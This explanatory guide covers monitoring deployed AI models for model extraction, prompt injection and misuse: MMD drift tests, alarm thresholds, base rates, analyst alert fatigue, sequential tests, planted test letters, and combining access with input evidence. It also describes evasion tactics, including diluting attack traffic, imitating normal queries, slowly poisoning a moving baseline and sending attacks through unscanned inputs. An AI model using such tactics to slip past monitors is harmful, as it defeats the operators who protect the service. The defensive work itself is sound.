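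- k is the kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. It equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
- The first term is the average similarity of two different baseline inputs.
- The second term is the same average for the new window.
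- The third term is twice the average similarity between a baseline input and a new one.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the baseline. If the new letters come from the same distribution, the other two averages are also about 0.60, and MMD² is about 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If someone instead sends many variations of one very typical letter, the average similarity might be 0.95 within the new window and 0.74 between the window and the baseline, which gives 0.60 + 0.95 − 1.48 = 0.07. Each of these letters is near the centre of the baseline, so it would get a low anomaly score, but together they are far less varied than normal letters. Whether 0.07 is high enough for an alarm depends on how much MMD² varies between harmless batches.

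### A trial on fourteen pairs of attacker and normal queries

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested MMD on queries from four published kinds of extraction attack. They paired each set of attack queries with normal queries, usually for the task that the copied model performs. One pair contrasts generated medical questions with real users' medical questions to a chatbot. Another contrasts reading-comprehension questions wrapped in an attacker's template with the same kind of questions without it. The other twelve contrast random or encyclopedia-based text with inputs such as film reviews, news items and yes-or-no questions. For each pair, the researchers did the following:

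1. They turned all queries into embeddings and set aside a fifth of the normal ones for measuring false alarms.
2. They drew two batches of 1,500 queries from the remaining normal ones, calculated MMD², and repeated this 1,000 times.
3. They set the threshold at the value that 95 percent of these scores did not exceed. This step required no examples of attacks.
4. They compared each test window of 1,500 queries with 20 normal batches and averaged the 20 scores.
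5. They counted an alarm if the average exceeded the threshold.

The test raised an alarm on 0.3 percent of harmless windows. It detected 59 percent of windows in which attack queries made up 5 percent of the traffic, 93.7 percent when they made up 10 percent, and all windows when they made up 25 percent or more.

The false-alarm rate was below 5 percent, even though 5 percent of harmless scores exceed the threshold, because averaging 20 comparisons per window removes much of the random variation. With only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3 percent.

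The researchers adapted six other methods to the same windows and also set their thresholds from normal traffic alone. The last four columns show detection rates by the attacker's share of the traffic.

| Method | What it measures | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between two whole batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance from the centre of normal queries | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
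| Pseudo-class energy | Poor fit with clusters of normal queries | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| DATE | Unusual wording, according to a network trained on normal text | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | Share of very similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| CAP | How much of the embedding space the queries cover | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between neighbouring queries | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

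Mahalanobis distance detected the most diluted attacks more often than MMD did, but it flagged one harmless window in seven. The table does not compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, so part of the difference in detection may come from a looser threshold. When Liu and colleagues lowered MMD's threshold on five of the pairs, its detection rate at a 5 percent share rose from 74.4 to 83.6 percent and its false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 1.6 percent.

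Detection also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At a share of 5 percent, MMD detected every window with the template-based questions but only 4 percent of windows in which encyclopedia text was mixed with reading-comprehension or yes-or-no questions. At 10 percent, it detected between 51 and 61 percent of windows for those two pairs and at least 99 percent for twelve others. The reading-comprehension and yes-or-no questions are both about encyclopedia articles, so the attacker's text resembles normal traffic.

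### Why small shares are hard to detect

The signal shrinks with the square of the attacker's share. If attack queries make up a share ρ of a window and the baseline is clean, the expected score is

MMD² = ρ² × D,

where D is the score that a window of attack queries alone would get. At a share of 10 percent, the signal is a hundredth of D, and at 5 percent it is a four-hundredth. Random variation in the score falls roughly in proportion to the size of the window. An attacker who halves his share therefore forces the operator to use a window about four times as large.

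In the experiments, the detection rate on five of the pairs at a 5 percent share rose from 1.2 percent with windows of 100 queries to 74.4 percent with windows of 1,500. The insurer's staff send 1,500 requests in about seven minutes, but a small company with 300 requests a day would need five days to fill the larger window. Calculation time is a smaller obstacle, since a full run took about 1.3 seconds per window.

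An attacker can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two such strategies against a model that classifies film reviews. When attack queries made up 5 percent of a window, the detection rate fell from 84 percent to 70 percent with one strategy and 78 percent with the other, but the test still caught every window with a share of 10 percent or more. Evasion also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 percent. They tested only this one attack, and a better-optimised one might lose less accuracy.

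### Attack queries in the baseline

Anyone who builds a baseline from past traffic assumes that the traffic contains no attacks. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is false by adding attack queries to the normal ones and recalculating the threshold.

| Attack queries in the baseline | False alarms | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
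| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the same formula. If attack queries make up a share c of the baseline, the expected score becomes (ρ − c)² × D, so only the difference between the two shares matters. In the table's four cases with a difference of five percentage points, the test raised an alarm in 57 to 63 percent of windows. When the shares are equal, the test can barely detect the attack.

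Suppose a competitor has been copying the insurer's model for months, and the competitor's queries make up 5 percent of both the baseline and current traffic. The test will rarely raise an alarm while the copying continues. When it stops, the remaining harmless traffic differs from the baseline and sets off the alarm. The researchers recommend starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling how new traffic enters the baseline.

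### Limits of the evidence

All the harmless windows came from the same collection as their baseline, so the experiment included no seasons, new customers or software updates. The false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent therefore shows how the test performs when normal traffic does not change. The researchers also drew 50 harmless windows of 1,500 queries from one held-out fifth of each collection, so many windows probably shared queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that an MMD test set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent had a rate of 11.6 percent on real weekly chat traffic.

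Most of the normal traffic also came from single-task research datasets. A general chatbot receives poems, computer code and homework on the same day, which may make an attack harder to detect.

### Finding the cause of a shift

An operator can narrow down the cause by splitting the shifted traffic and calculating the PSI or MMD for each part:

1. Repeat the test on the next window and compare both with the same weeks in earlier years. A shift that disappears may have been chance, and one that returns every summer is probably seasonal.
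2. Split the traffic by account, leaving out the largest contributors one at a time.
3. Split it by region. Hail damage should be concentrated where the storm passed.
4. Split it by client version, meaning the version of the application that sent the request. If only letters from version 5.2 changed, the update is the first thing to examine.
5. Split it by model release and prompt version. A new model that asks more follow-up questions changes what users write next, even if the users themselves have not changed.
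6. Check data quality. Count missing fields, duplicates and unusually short texts, and look for changed units or file formats.
7. Read a sample of inputs from the part that shifted. If no harmless cause explains them, pass the case to the security team along with the accounts, times and examples.

For the sixth step, the insurer can run 1,000 stored letters through its embedding software again. If the new embeddings differ from the stored ones, the software has changed, and the shift may not come from the letters at all.

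A measurement can also change for reasons outside the company. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender checks many people's credit records for marketing. Each check adds an enquiry to a person's file, and a bank's model may treat several recent enquiries as a sign of risk. The customers then look riskier, although their finances have not changed.

Splitting the data into more parts creates more chances for a false alarm. With 40 independent parts and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33 percent. Statistics from small parts also vary more, so the operator should calculate each part's threshold for its size.

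A harmless cause may explain only part of a shift. After a hailstorm, the insurer can exclude letters from the affected region and retest the rest. If the score remains high, something besides the storm is contributing, and an attacker may be using the busy period as cover.

The insurer should check for data faults before investigating an attack because faults are often quick to check, but an urgent response should not wait for this check. For example, if the access log already shows a stolen key in use, the insurer should block the key first. An attack can also cause a data fault, for example if an intruder changed the data feed, so the insurer should find out who made the change.

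### Cloudflare's bot-detection models

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses machine learning to judge whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. In *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*, Means writes that the company used to monitor these models by tracking the share of requests they classified as bots. If this share rose, staff had to investigate by hand whether more bots had arrived or the model had started to mistake people for bots.

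Cloudflare now also tests its models on recent traffic whose source it knows with high confidence. The labels come from separate detection rules, customer feedback and research on attacks. Software calculates the models' accuracy on this traffic by features such as browser and network. A drop in accuracy shows that a change has affected the models' decisions, which a drift test alone cannot show. The insurer could do something similar with letters its staff have already classified.

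In the first results, the main model performed poorly on HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. The model's training data had not included this traffic. After Cloudflare trained a new version of the model, accuracy on HTTP/3 requests was more than 3.5 times as high.

In another case, the model began to classify legitimate visitors as bots. Accuracy fell on residential networks, where Cloudflare expects mostly human traffic. The company was also releasing new software to one group of data centres at a time, and the drop appeared in the same order, which suggested that the release was the cause. Staff reversed the release before it reached most data centres, and accuracy recovered.

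The right baseline for normal traffic can also differ between customers. Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) describes models that learn each website's normal traffic, including changes caused by seasons and marketing campaigns. For example, slow, sequential requests for every entry in a game's player rankings would be unusual on a site where most players send rapid requests to find opponents. In early tests, Cloudflare's existing bot score would have missed 34 percent of the requests that the new models flagged as scraping (automated copying of a site's content). Cloudflare gives no false-alarm rate for these models, so some of those additional requests may have come from legitimate visitors.

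When a data fault caused a major outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025, staff first suspected an attack. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions at 11:05 caused duplicate rows in the query that produces a list of the features, or input traits, that the bot-detection model uses. The resulting file doubled in size and exceeded the limit of 200 features in the software that handles web traffic. Requests failed on the newer version of this software. The older version gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people.

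The symptoms resembled an attack. The system regenerated the file every five minutes, and only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and the company had recently seen a series of large attacks. Staff stopped distributing new files at 14:24, about three hours after the first errors, and restored an earlier version. Counting the rows in each new file before distributing it could have revealed the fault before any customer noticed. Cloudflare has since begun tightening its checks on the configuration files it generates to match its checks on files from users.

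## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring detection

A detector that does well in a trial can produce far too many false alarms on live traffic, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are hostile. A detector with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags 95 hostile requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 95 / 10,094, or 0.9 percent.

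### How rare attacks reduce precision

The general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the hostile share of the traffic, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In a trial with equal numbers of hostile and harmless inputs, the same detector has a precision of 99 percent. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also calculates precision for traffic in which 1, 5 or 10 percent of texts are harmful. It uses cautious estimates of both rates, because a detector that happens to raise no false alarm in a small test would otherwise appear to have a precision of 100 percent however rare attacks are.

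*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. Even a detector that catches every hostile record needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70 percent reduces precision only to 58 percent, so the false-alarm rate matters much more. If the installation accepts 100 false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

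Prompt-injection detectors have the same problem. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Its own detector caught 65 percent of attacks, and the best earlier one caught 9 percent. With 100 injections in a million requests, the better detector would raise 65 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 6 percent.

An operator can raise precision by testing only the traffic where an attack is possible. Jacob and colleagues note that people who chat directly with a model are unlikely to inject instructions against themselves. Suppose a tenth of the requests contain outside material, such as customers' letters, and all 100 injections are among them. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, testing only those requests cuts the false alarms to 100 and raises precision to 40 percent.

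### What false alarms do to the people who check them

A security operations centre is the team that receives, investigates and answers security alarms. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the centre at a US supercomputing facility received between 2018 and 2022. The nine-member team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01 percent of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attempts, and 49 percent were benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have an ordinary explanation. The network monitoring could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

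In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most of these supposed false alarms were benign triggers, meaning that the tool had correctly detected an event that turned out to be legitimate. An insurer whose detector flags a harmless letter because it sounds like an attack needs to improve the detector, but if the detector flags an employee's authorised test of the model, the security team needs a list of approved tests.

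Alahmadi and colleagues also describe how the US retailer Target ignored a real alarm in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection tool found malware designed to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

Experimental evidence on how false alarms affect judgement is less clear. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited mainly through university courses and mailing lists, judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant places. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The second group took about 40 percent longer, and its median precision was 33 percent, compared with 80 percent for the first. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

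The base rate explains most of the drop in precision. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the skill it showed on its own, its precision would have been about 39 percent. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly. The experiment therefore shows slower work more clearly than worse judgement. A session of about an hour also cannot show the effect of months of false alarms. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless.

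Experienced staff may also find it hard to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees judged real alarms from their own centre. They were right in 83 percent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Without one, a colleague can't easily check the decision, and a data scientist can't easily use it to improve the detector.

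*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alarms, skimming the list by severity and relying too heavily on the tools' own scores. An attacker can exploit each of these habits.

In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) propose using language models as apprentices that learn from analysts and take over repetitive checks. A model that reads alarms about prompt injection will also read the hostile text, so the operator should test whether that text can mislead this model too.

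### Starting from the number of alarms a team can check

If a model receives a million requests a day and the team can examine only 100 alarms a day, the false alarm rate has to stay below about 0.01 percent. This is a hundredth of the detector's original rate, and the detector may miss many attacks at the stricter threshold.

Raising alarms per account allows a higher false-alarm rate. If the million requests come from 20,000 accounts, 100 false alarms a day correspond to 0.5 percent of accounts. The operator can also require several flagged requests before raising an alarm. Suppose each account sends 50 requests a day, five attackers send 20 hostile requests each, and the detector has the rates that Jacob and colleagues measured. The operator raises an alarm after three flagged requests from one account in a day. If the flags are independent, this rule detects all five attackers almost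 every day and raises about two false alarms every five days.

In practice, flags are rarely independent. A security trainer who discusses attacks all day might trigger the detector with every message, and 20 such customers would cause 20 false alarms a day. The rule also misses an attacker who needs only one request. The operator could set a much stricter threshold for single requests that could cause serious harm, such as those that lead an agent to propose a payment.

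Merging repeated alarms also saves time. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules cause significantly more work if they do not limit repeated alerts or do not distinguish failed attacks from successful ones.

The team also needs spare capacity for busy periods. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that surges in alerts cause more serious failures than the usual volume does. Suppose the team can check 100 alarms a day and normally receives 80. If a hailstorm raises the number to 400 a day for three days, 900 alarms remain unchecked. Clearing them with the usual spare capacity of 20 a day takes 45 days.

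Analysts can work down a ranked list of alerts until their time runs out, instead of using a fixed threshold. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that moves an alert up the list if, for example, the same machine triggers several different rules within a short time. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together they suggest an infection.

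The method's chance of ranking a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one averaged 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. However, the method also used alerts that arrived after the one it was ranking. A version that used only earlier alerts averaged 0.75, so analysts who need to act immediately may gain little. Attacks also caused between 1 and 98 percent of the alerts in these datasets, far more than the 0.01 percent that Yang and colleagues found.

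### Setting a threshold from past traffic

An operator can set a threshold for single requests without any examples of attacks:

1. Collect past requests and remove known attacks.
2. Score them with the same software version that will score live traffic.
3. Choose the score that only the permitted share exceeds. For a rate of 0.01 percent and a million requests, 100 requests should score higher.
4. Check the false-alarm rate on a later period that played no part in choosing the threshold.
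5. Run the detector on live traffic without acting on its results, and count the alarms.

A baseline of 1,000 requests is too small to set a threshold that 0.01 percent of requests should exceed, because that is only one request in 10,000. With a million independent requests, the number that exceed the threshold typically varies by about 10 percent by chance.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. They set the thresholds so that each version flagged 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats. The final system flagged 0.05 percent of live traffic in a trial that did not affect users. At a million requests a day, that would be 500 flags, which is acceptable for automatic blocking but too many for a team that can read 100 a day.

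One version screened all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passed about 10 percent of it to a stronger one. This saves computing power, but any attack the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

For tests of whole traffic windows, the operator should use complete past days or weeks, because shuffling individual requests into artificial periods separates requests that naturally arrive together. Suppose the insurer flags about 10 unusual letters on nine days out of ten, and 110 on the tenth because of a storm or a scanner fault. Shuffling the letters across days gives every artificial day about 20, the overall average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A threshold of 34 then seems to cause almost no false alarms, but on real days it raises one about every ten days.

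### How many past periods are enough

Suppose the insurer has scores for 24 past weeks and uses the highest as its threshold. If the next week is harmless and its score comes from the same distribution, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 25, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1/25, or 4 percent. Lowering this chance to 1 percent requires 99 past weeks. At 4 percent, a single weekly test produces about two false alarms a year, which few teams would mind, but 50 separate weekly tests produce an average of two a week.

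Showing that the false-alarm rate is low takes even longer. If the true weekly rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still about 5 percent when p is 12 percent and n is 24. An operator that has seen no false alarm in 24 weeks therefore cannot rule out a true rate of about 12 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on p after n weeks without a false alarm is 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most 1 percent takes about 300 such weeks, or nearly six years.

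Cutting each week into many overlapping windows does not make up for having few weeks of data. Khilar had 960 harmless test windows from only 24 weeks, and none raised a false alarm. If the windows had been independent, this result would have put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the false alarm rate. Because windows from the same week share its news, holidays and faults, the correct upper limit was about 12 percent.

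Shorter periods provide more data, but neighbouring days often resemble each other. If a hailstorm affects five days, those days are closer to one independent example for the insurer than to five.

### Updating the baseline without absorbing an attack

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as customers and products change. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early chat traffic later caused alarms in 12 percent of harmless weeks instead of the intended 1 percent. A moving baseline adapts to such changes, but it also rises when a thief slowly increases their use.

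Suppose the insurer normally receives 1,000 questions a week on one topic and raises an alarm when the number exceeds the average of the previous eight weeks by 150. A competitor who is copying the model sends 10 questions the first week and 10 more each week after that, so the total stays only about 45 above the eight-week average. After a year the competitor is sending 520 questions a week, usually without having triggered an alarm.

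The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of an early, trusted baseline beside the moving one. The competitor's questions exceed the frozen average by 150 in week 15. The two results together also help to describe the change:

| Moving baseline | Frozen baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change |
| No alarm | Alarm | A gradual change, or an older sudden one that the moving baseline has absorbed |
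| Alarm | No alarm | A return to earlier behaviour, perhaps because an attack has stopped |

A frozen copy does not distinguish a patient attacker from a growing business, and it is only a partial defence. In one of Khilar's experiments, slow growth during the calibration weeks cut the detection rate from 95 to 12 percent, and using a frozen copy raised it only to 44 percent.

The operator can reduce the risk by waiting several weeks before adding new traffic to the baseline, and by leaving out periods with unexplained alarms. It should also record every change to the threshold and who approved it. If the threshold rises month after month, the operator should investigate, even if nothing has exceeded it.

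### Adding up evidence over several weeks

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a week has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. A sequential test controls this risk by adding up evidence over time. Suppose a weekly score is high in 50 percent of weeks with an attack and in 10 percent of harmless weeks. The test works as follows:

1. Start with an evidence value of 1.
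2. After a high week, multiply it by 0.50 / 0.10 = 5.
3. After a low week, multiply it by 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56.
4. Raise an alarm when the value reaches 100.

If high and low weeks alternate, starting with a high one, the value goes from 5 to 2.8, 13.9, 7.7, 38.6, 21.4 and 107, and the alarm comes in week seven, when the value passes 100. Without an attack, the chance that the value reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds only if the probabilities for harmless weeks are correct, so a sequential test still needs a good baseline.

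The average delay is roughly

weeks = ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm, and D is the average weekly increase in the logarithm of the evidence during an attack. Here D is 0.51, so the delay is 4.6 / 0.51 = 9 weeks. If the attacker imitates normal users well enough that only 30 percent of attack weeks are high, a test designed for that rate has a D of 0.15 and needs about 30 weeks. Imitation therefore delays detection, but prevents it only if it removes the difference completely.

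In Khilar's experiments, a weekly test took one week to detect an obvious campaign to steal a model's answers, and a sequential test took about three. A small model trained on the stolen answers had improved by 8.8 percentage points on a school mathematics test after one week and by 12.7 after three. However, the weekly test raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of harmless runs.

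A long quiet period also delays detection, because many low weeks push the evidence value close to zero before an attack begins. The operator can reset the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. This removes the lifetime guarantee, but in this example false alarms would still be at least 100 weeks apart on average. The insurer could use this test to detect slow copying, alongside an immediate alarm for sudden, large attacks.

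Waiting can also help when the team responds to individual users. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hostile, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which delay the response. Delay suits a suspicious series of questions better than a stolen key that is costing thousands of dollars an hour.

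### Testing the whole chain with planted attacks

A good detector is of no use if its alarm never reaches an analyst. The insurer can test the whole chain by sending its own letters with hidden but harmless instructions, such as a request to add a certain code word to the summary. In this invented test, it sends 40 such letters over two months:

| Stage | Letters that reached it |
|---|---|
| The log contains a complete record | 38 |
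| The score exceeds the threshold | 30 |
| The alarm appears in the analysts' list | 29 |
| An analyst opens it within a day | 24 |
| The analyst recognises the attack | 20 |

The detector flagged 30 of the 38 letters it could test, or 79 percent, but the whole chain detected only 20 of all 40, or 50 percent. The chain lost more letters after the alarm reached the analysts than at the detector, so a better detector alone would not solve the problem. With only 40 letters, the true rate for the whole chain could be from about 35 to 65 percent.

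Analysts should not know which letters are tests, but someone on duty should, so that a test does not lead to a blocked customer or a call to the police. The insurer should record which letters are tests in a separate, restricted file and remove those letters from the baseline afterwards. It should also simulate other kinds of attack, such as using a test key from an unfamiliar network or slowly sending a series of near-copies.

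The insurer should run the detector on the same traffic window with and without the planted requests. Khilar counted a detection only if the alarm occurred with the planted requests and not without them. Otherwise, a false alarm in the same week would have counted as a detection.

Uetz and colleagues simulated a more elaborate attack in a company's live network. The attacker entered an application server, installed a backdoor, copied confidential files and encrypted others. Over about six days, one security tool produced 15,060 alerts, of which 1,866 came from the attack.

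Planted alarms can also test whether analysts are paying attention. In the experiment with simulated login alarms, two of the 52 alarms contained instructions to select a particular answer. One participant answered one of these incorrectly, and the researchers discarded their results.

Planted tests cover only attacks the defenders thought of, so after a real incident the operator should rerun the stored requests through the detector and find which stage of the detection chain failed.

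### Measures to report

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by attack type | Detected attacks divided by planted attacks, separately for each type | Many easy tests can hide failure on a difficult type |
| Time to detection | Time from the first hostile request to the moment an analyst recognises the attack | An average that leaves out undetected attacks looks too good |
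| Alarms per analyst | Alarms a day divided by the analysts on duty, with the busiest day shown too | A low number may mean that the threshold is too high |
| Precision | Confirmed attacks divided by all alarms that analysts investigated | Planted tests raise it if the operator counts them |
| Share of traffic covered | Requests that the detector tested divided by all requests | The untested part may be the easiest to attack |

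The insurer can include undetected attacks in the time measure by reporting the share of all attacks it detected within an hour, a day and a week. If it detects six of ten attacks within an hour and never notices the other four, "60 percent within an hour" is more informative than an average detection time of 30 minutes, which leaves out the four missed attacks.

Other common measures can make security worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against judging staff by how many alarms they process or how quickly they close them. Analysts can improve both numbers by dismissing alarms as false without investigating. The centre also warns against counting detection rules, since this rewards staff for writing more of them.

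All the other measures apply only to the requests that the detector covers. If a detector catches 95 percent of the attacks it checks but only 80 percent of requests pass through it, it catches at most 76 percent of attacks spread evenly over the traffic. An attacker who discovers that the detector skips scanned letters can avoid it by sending every attack as a scan.

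## Combining access evidence with input evidence

A detector for rare attacks raises mostly false alarms, and a second kind of evidence can remove many of them. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts on a model provider's service is hostile. An access alarm, such as one for sudden volume from an unfamiliar network, fires for 80 percent of hostile accounts and 1.6 percent of harmless ones. An input alarm, such as one for systematic querying, fires for 80 percent of hostile accounts and 2 percent of harmless ones. With either alarm alone, a flagged account has only about a 0.5 percent chance of being hostile. If an account triggers both, the chance can rise to 17 percent, but only if harmless accounts rarely trigger both for the same reason.

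### What a second alarm adds

If the provider has a million accounts, 100 of them are hostile. The table shows how many accounts each rule flags.

| Rule | Hostile accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access alarm | 80 | 15,998 | 0.5% |
| Input alarm | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| At least one alarm, if independent | 96 | 35,676 | 0.3% |
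| Both alarms, if independent | 64 | 320 | 17% |
| Both alarms, if half the harmless accounts with an access alarm also trigger the input alarm | 64 | 7,999 | 0.8% |

Odds make the difference between the last two rows easier to see. Before any alarm, the odds that an account is hostile are 1 to 9,999. An access alarm is 80 / 1.6 = 50 times as common among hostile accounts as among harmless ones, and an input alarm is 80 / 2 = 40 times as common. If the alarms are independent, both together raise the odds to 50 × 40 / 9,999 = 0.2, a 17 percent chance that the account is hostile. In the last row, an input alarm occurs in 50 percent of the harmless accounts that already have an access alarm, so it is only 80 / 50 = 1.6 times as common among hostile accounts. Both alarms together then raise the odds to only 50 × 1.6 / 9,999 = 0.008.

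Harmless alarms from access logs and input statistics often have the same cause. A company that processes documents in a nightly batch sends thousands of requests at an odd hour, and they all follow one template. A hailstorm can also trigger both kinds of alarm at the insurer.

The provider can estimate this overlap without examples of attacks, since nearly all its accounts are harmless. It takes the accounts that had an access alarm on a given day and calculates what share also had an input alarm. The second alarm is very informative if that share is close to 2 percent, but adds little if it is close to 50 percent.

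Separate baselines for different kinds of customer can reduce the overlap. Suppose 8,000 automated customers cause almost all of it. Of the other 992,000 accounts, about 0.8 percent have an access alarm and 1.2 percent have an input alarm. If the alarms are independent in this group, about 97 harmless accounts have both. If all the hostile accounts are also in this group, the chance that a flagged account is hostile rises to 40 percent. The provider should not exempt automated customers altogether, because model extraction is also automated and an attacker could register as an automated customer.

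The period over which the provider combines alarms also matters. Suppose the rates above are daily and each day is independent. Over 30 days, 38 percent of harmless accounts would have at least one access alarm and 45 percent would have at least one input alarm. A rule that flags accounts with both alarms in the same 30 days would flag more than one harmless account in six.

### Three ways to join the records

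The simplest design requires both alarms to fire. Analysts can understand it easily, and each case gives them two facts to check. But it misses attacks that leave a trace in only one record, as when a thief asks ordinary questions with a stolen key or an employee opens a letter with hidden instructions. The operator therefore still needs separate alarms for signs that are serious by themselves.

A joint score can give a strong sign more weight than a weak one. If a is the access evidence about an account and i is the input evidence, the score is

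score = ln [P(a | hostile) / P(a | harmless)] + ln [P(i | hostile, a) / P(i | harmless, a)].

The second term adjusts for the access evidence, so it does not count the nightly batch job twice. Suppose 20 percent of hostile accounts and one in 50,000 harmless accounts use a network address that belonged to a banned account. This sign is 10,000 times as common among hostile accounts. An account with this sign has about a 17 percent chance of being hostile even if its inputs raise no alarm. An account with two ordinary alarms has the same chance, but a rule that requires both alarms would ignore the first account.

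The provider can count how often each combination occurs among harmless accounts. The frequencies among hostile accounts are much harder to estimate, because the provider may have only a few confirmed attacks and some planted tests. A joint score is also harder to explain to a customer whose account the provider has suspended.

The third design starts with a lead in one record and uses the other to expand it. Suppose the provider bans an account and finds 200 others that paid with the same card or used the same proxy, a server that forwards traffic and hides its origin. If 50 of them are hostile, the same input alarm that was almost useless across a million accounts would flag 40 hostile accounts and only three harmless ones, so 93 percent of the accounts it flagged would be hostile.

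The insurer can do this on a small scale. When a detector flags a letter with hidden instructions, analysts can use the document ID to find the customer account that uploaded the letter and every employee who opened it. They can then read the account's other letters, including those that scored below the detector's threshold.

Two investigations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show that a lead can start in either access or input evidence. One began in May 2026, when a content filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Investigators then found that the request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, sent its traffic through US servers to avoid regional blocks, and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

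In the other case, the account had a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and the filters had not blocked it. The case also shows a risk of this design, since the other customers' only known connection to that research was the reseller.

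### Evidence from the distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a heavy user might have in a day. Anthropic said it had identified those responsible with high confidence.

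| Company | Exchanges | What the requests showed | What the access data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer; tasks that used Claude to grade answers | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
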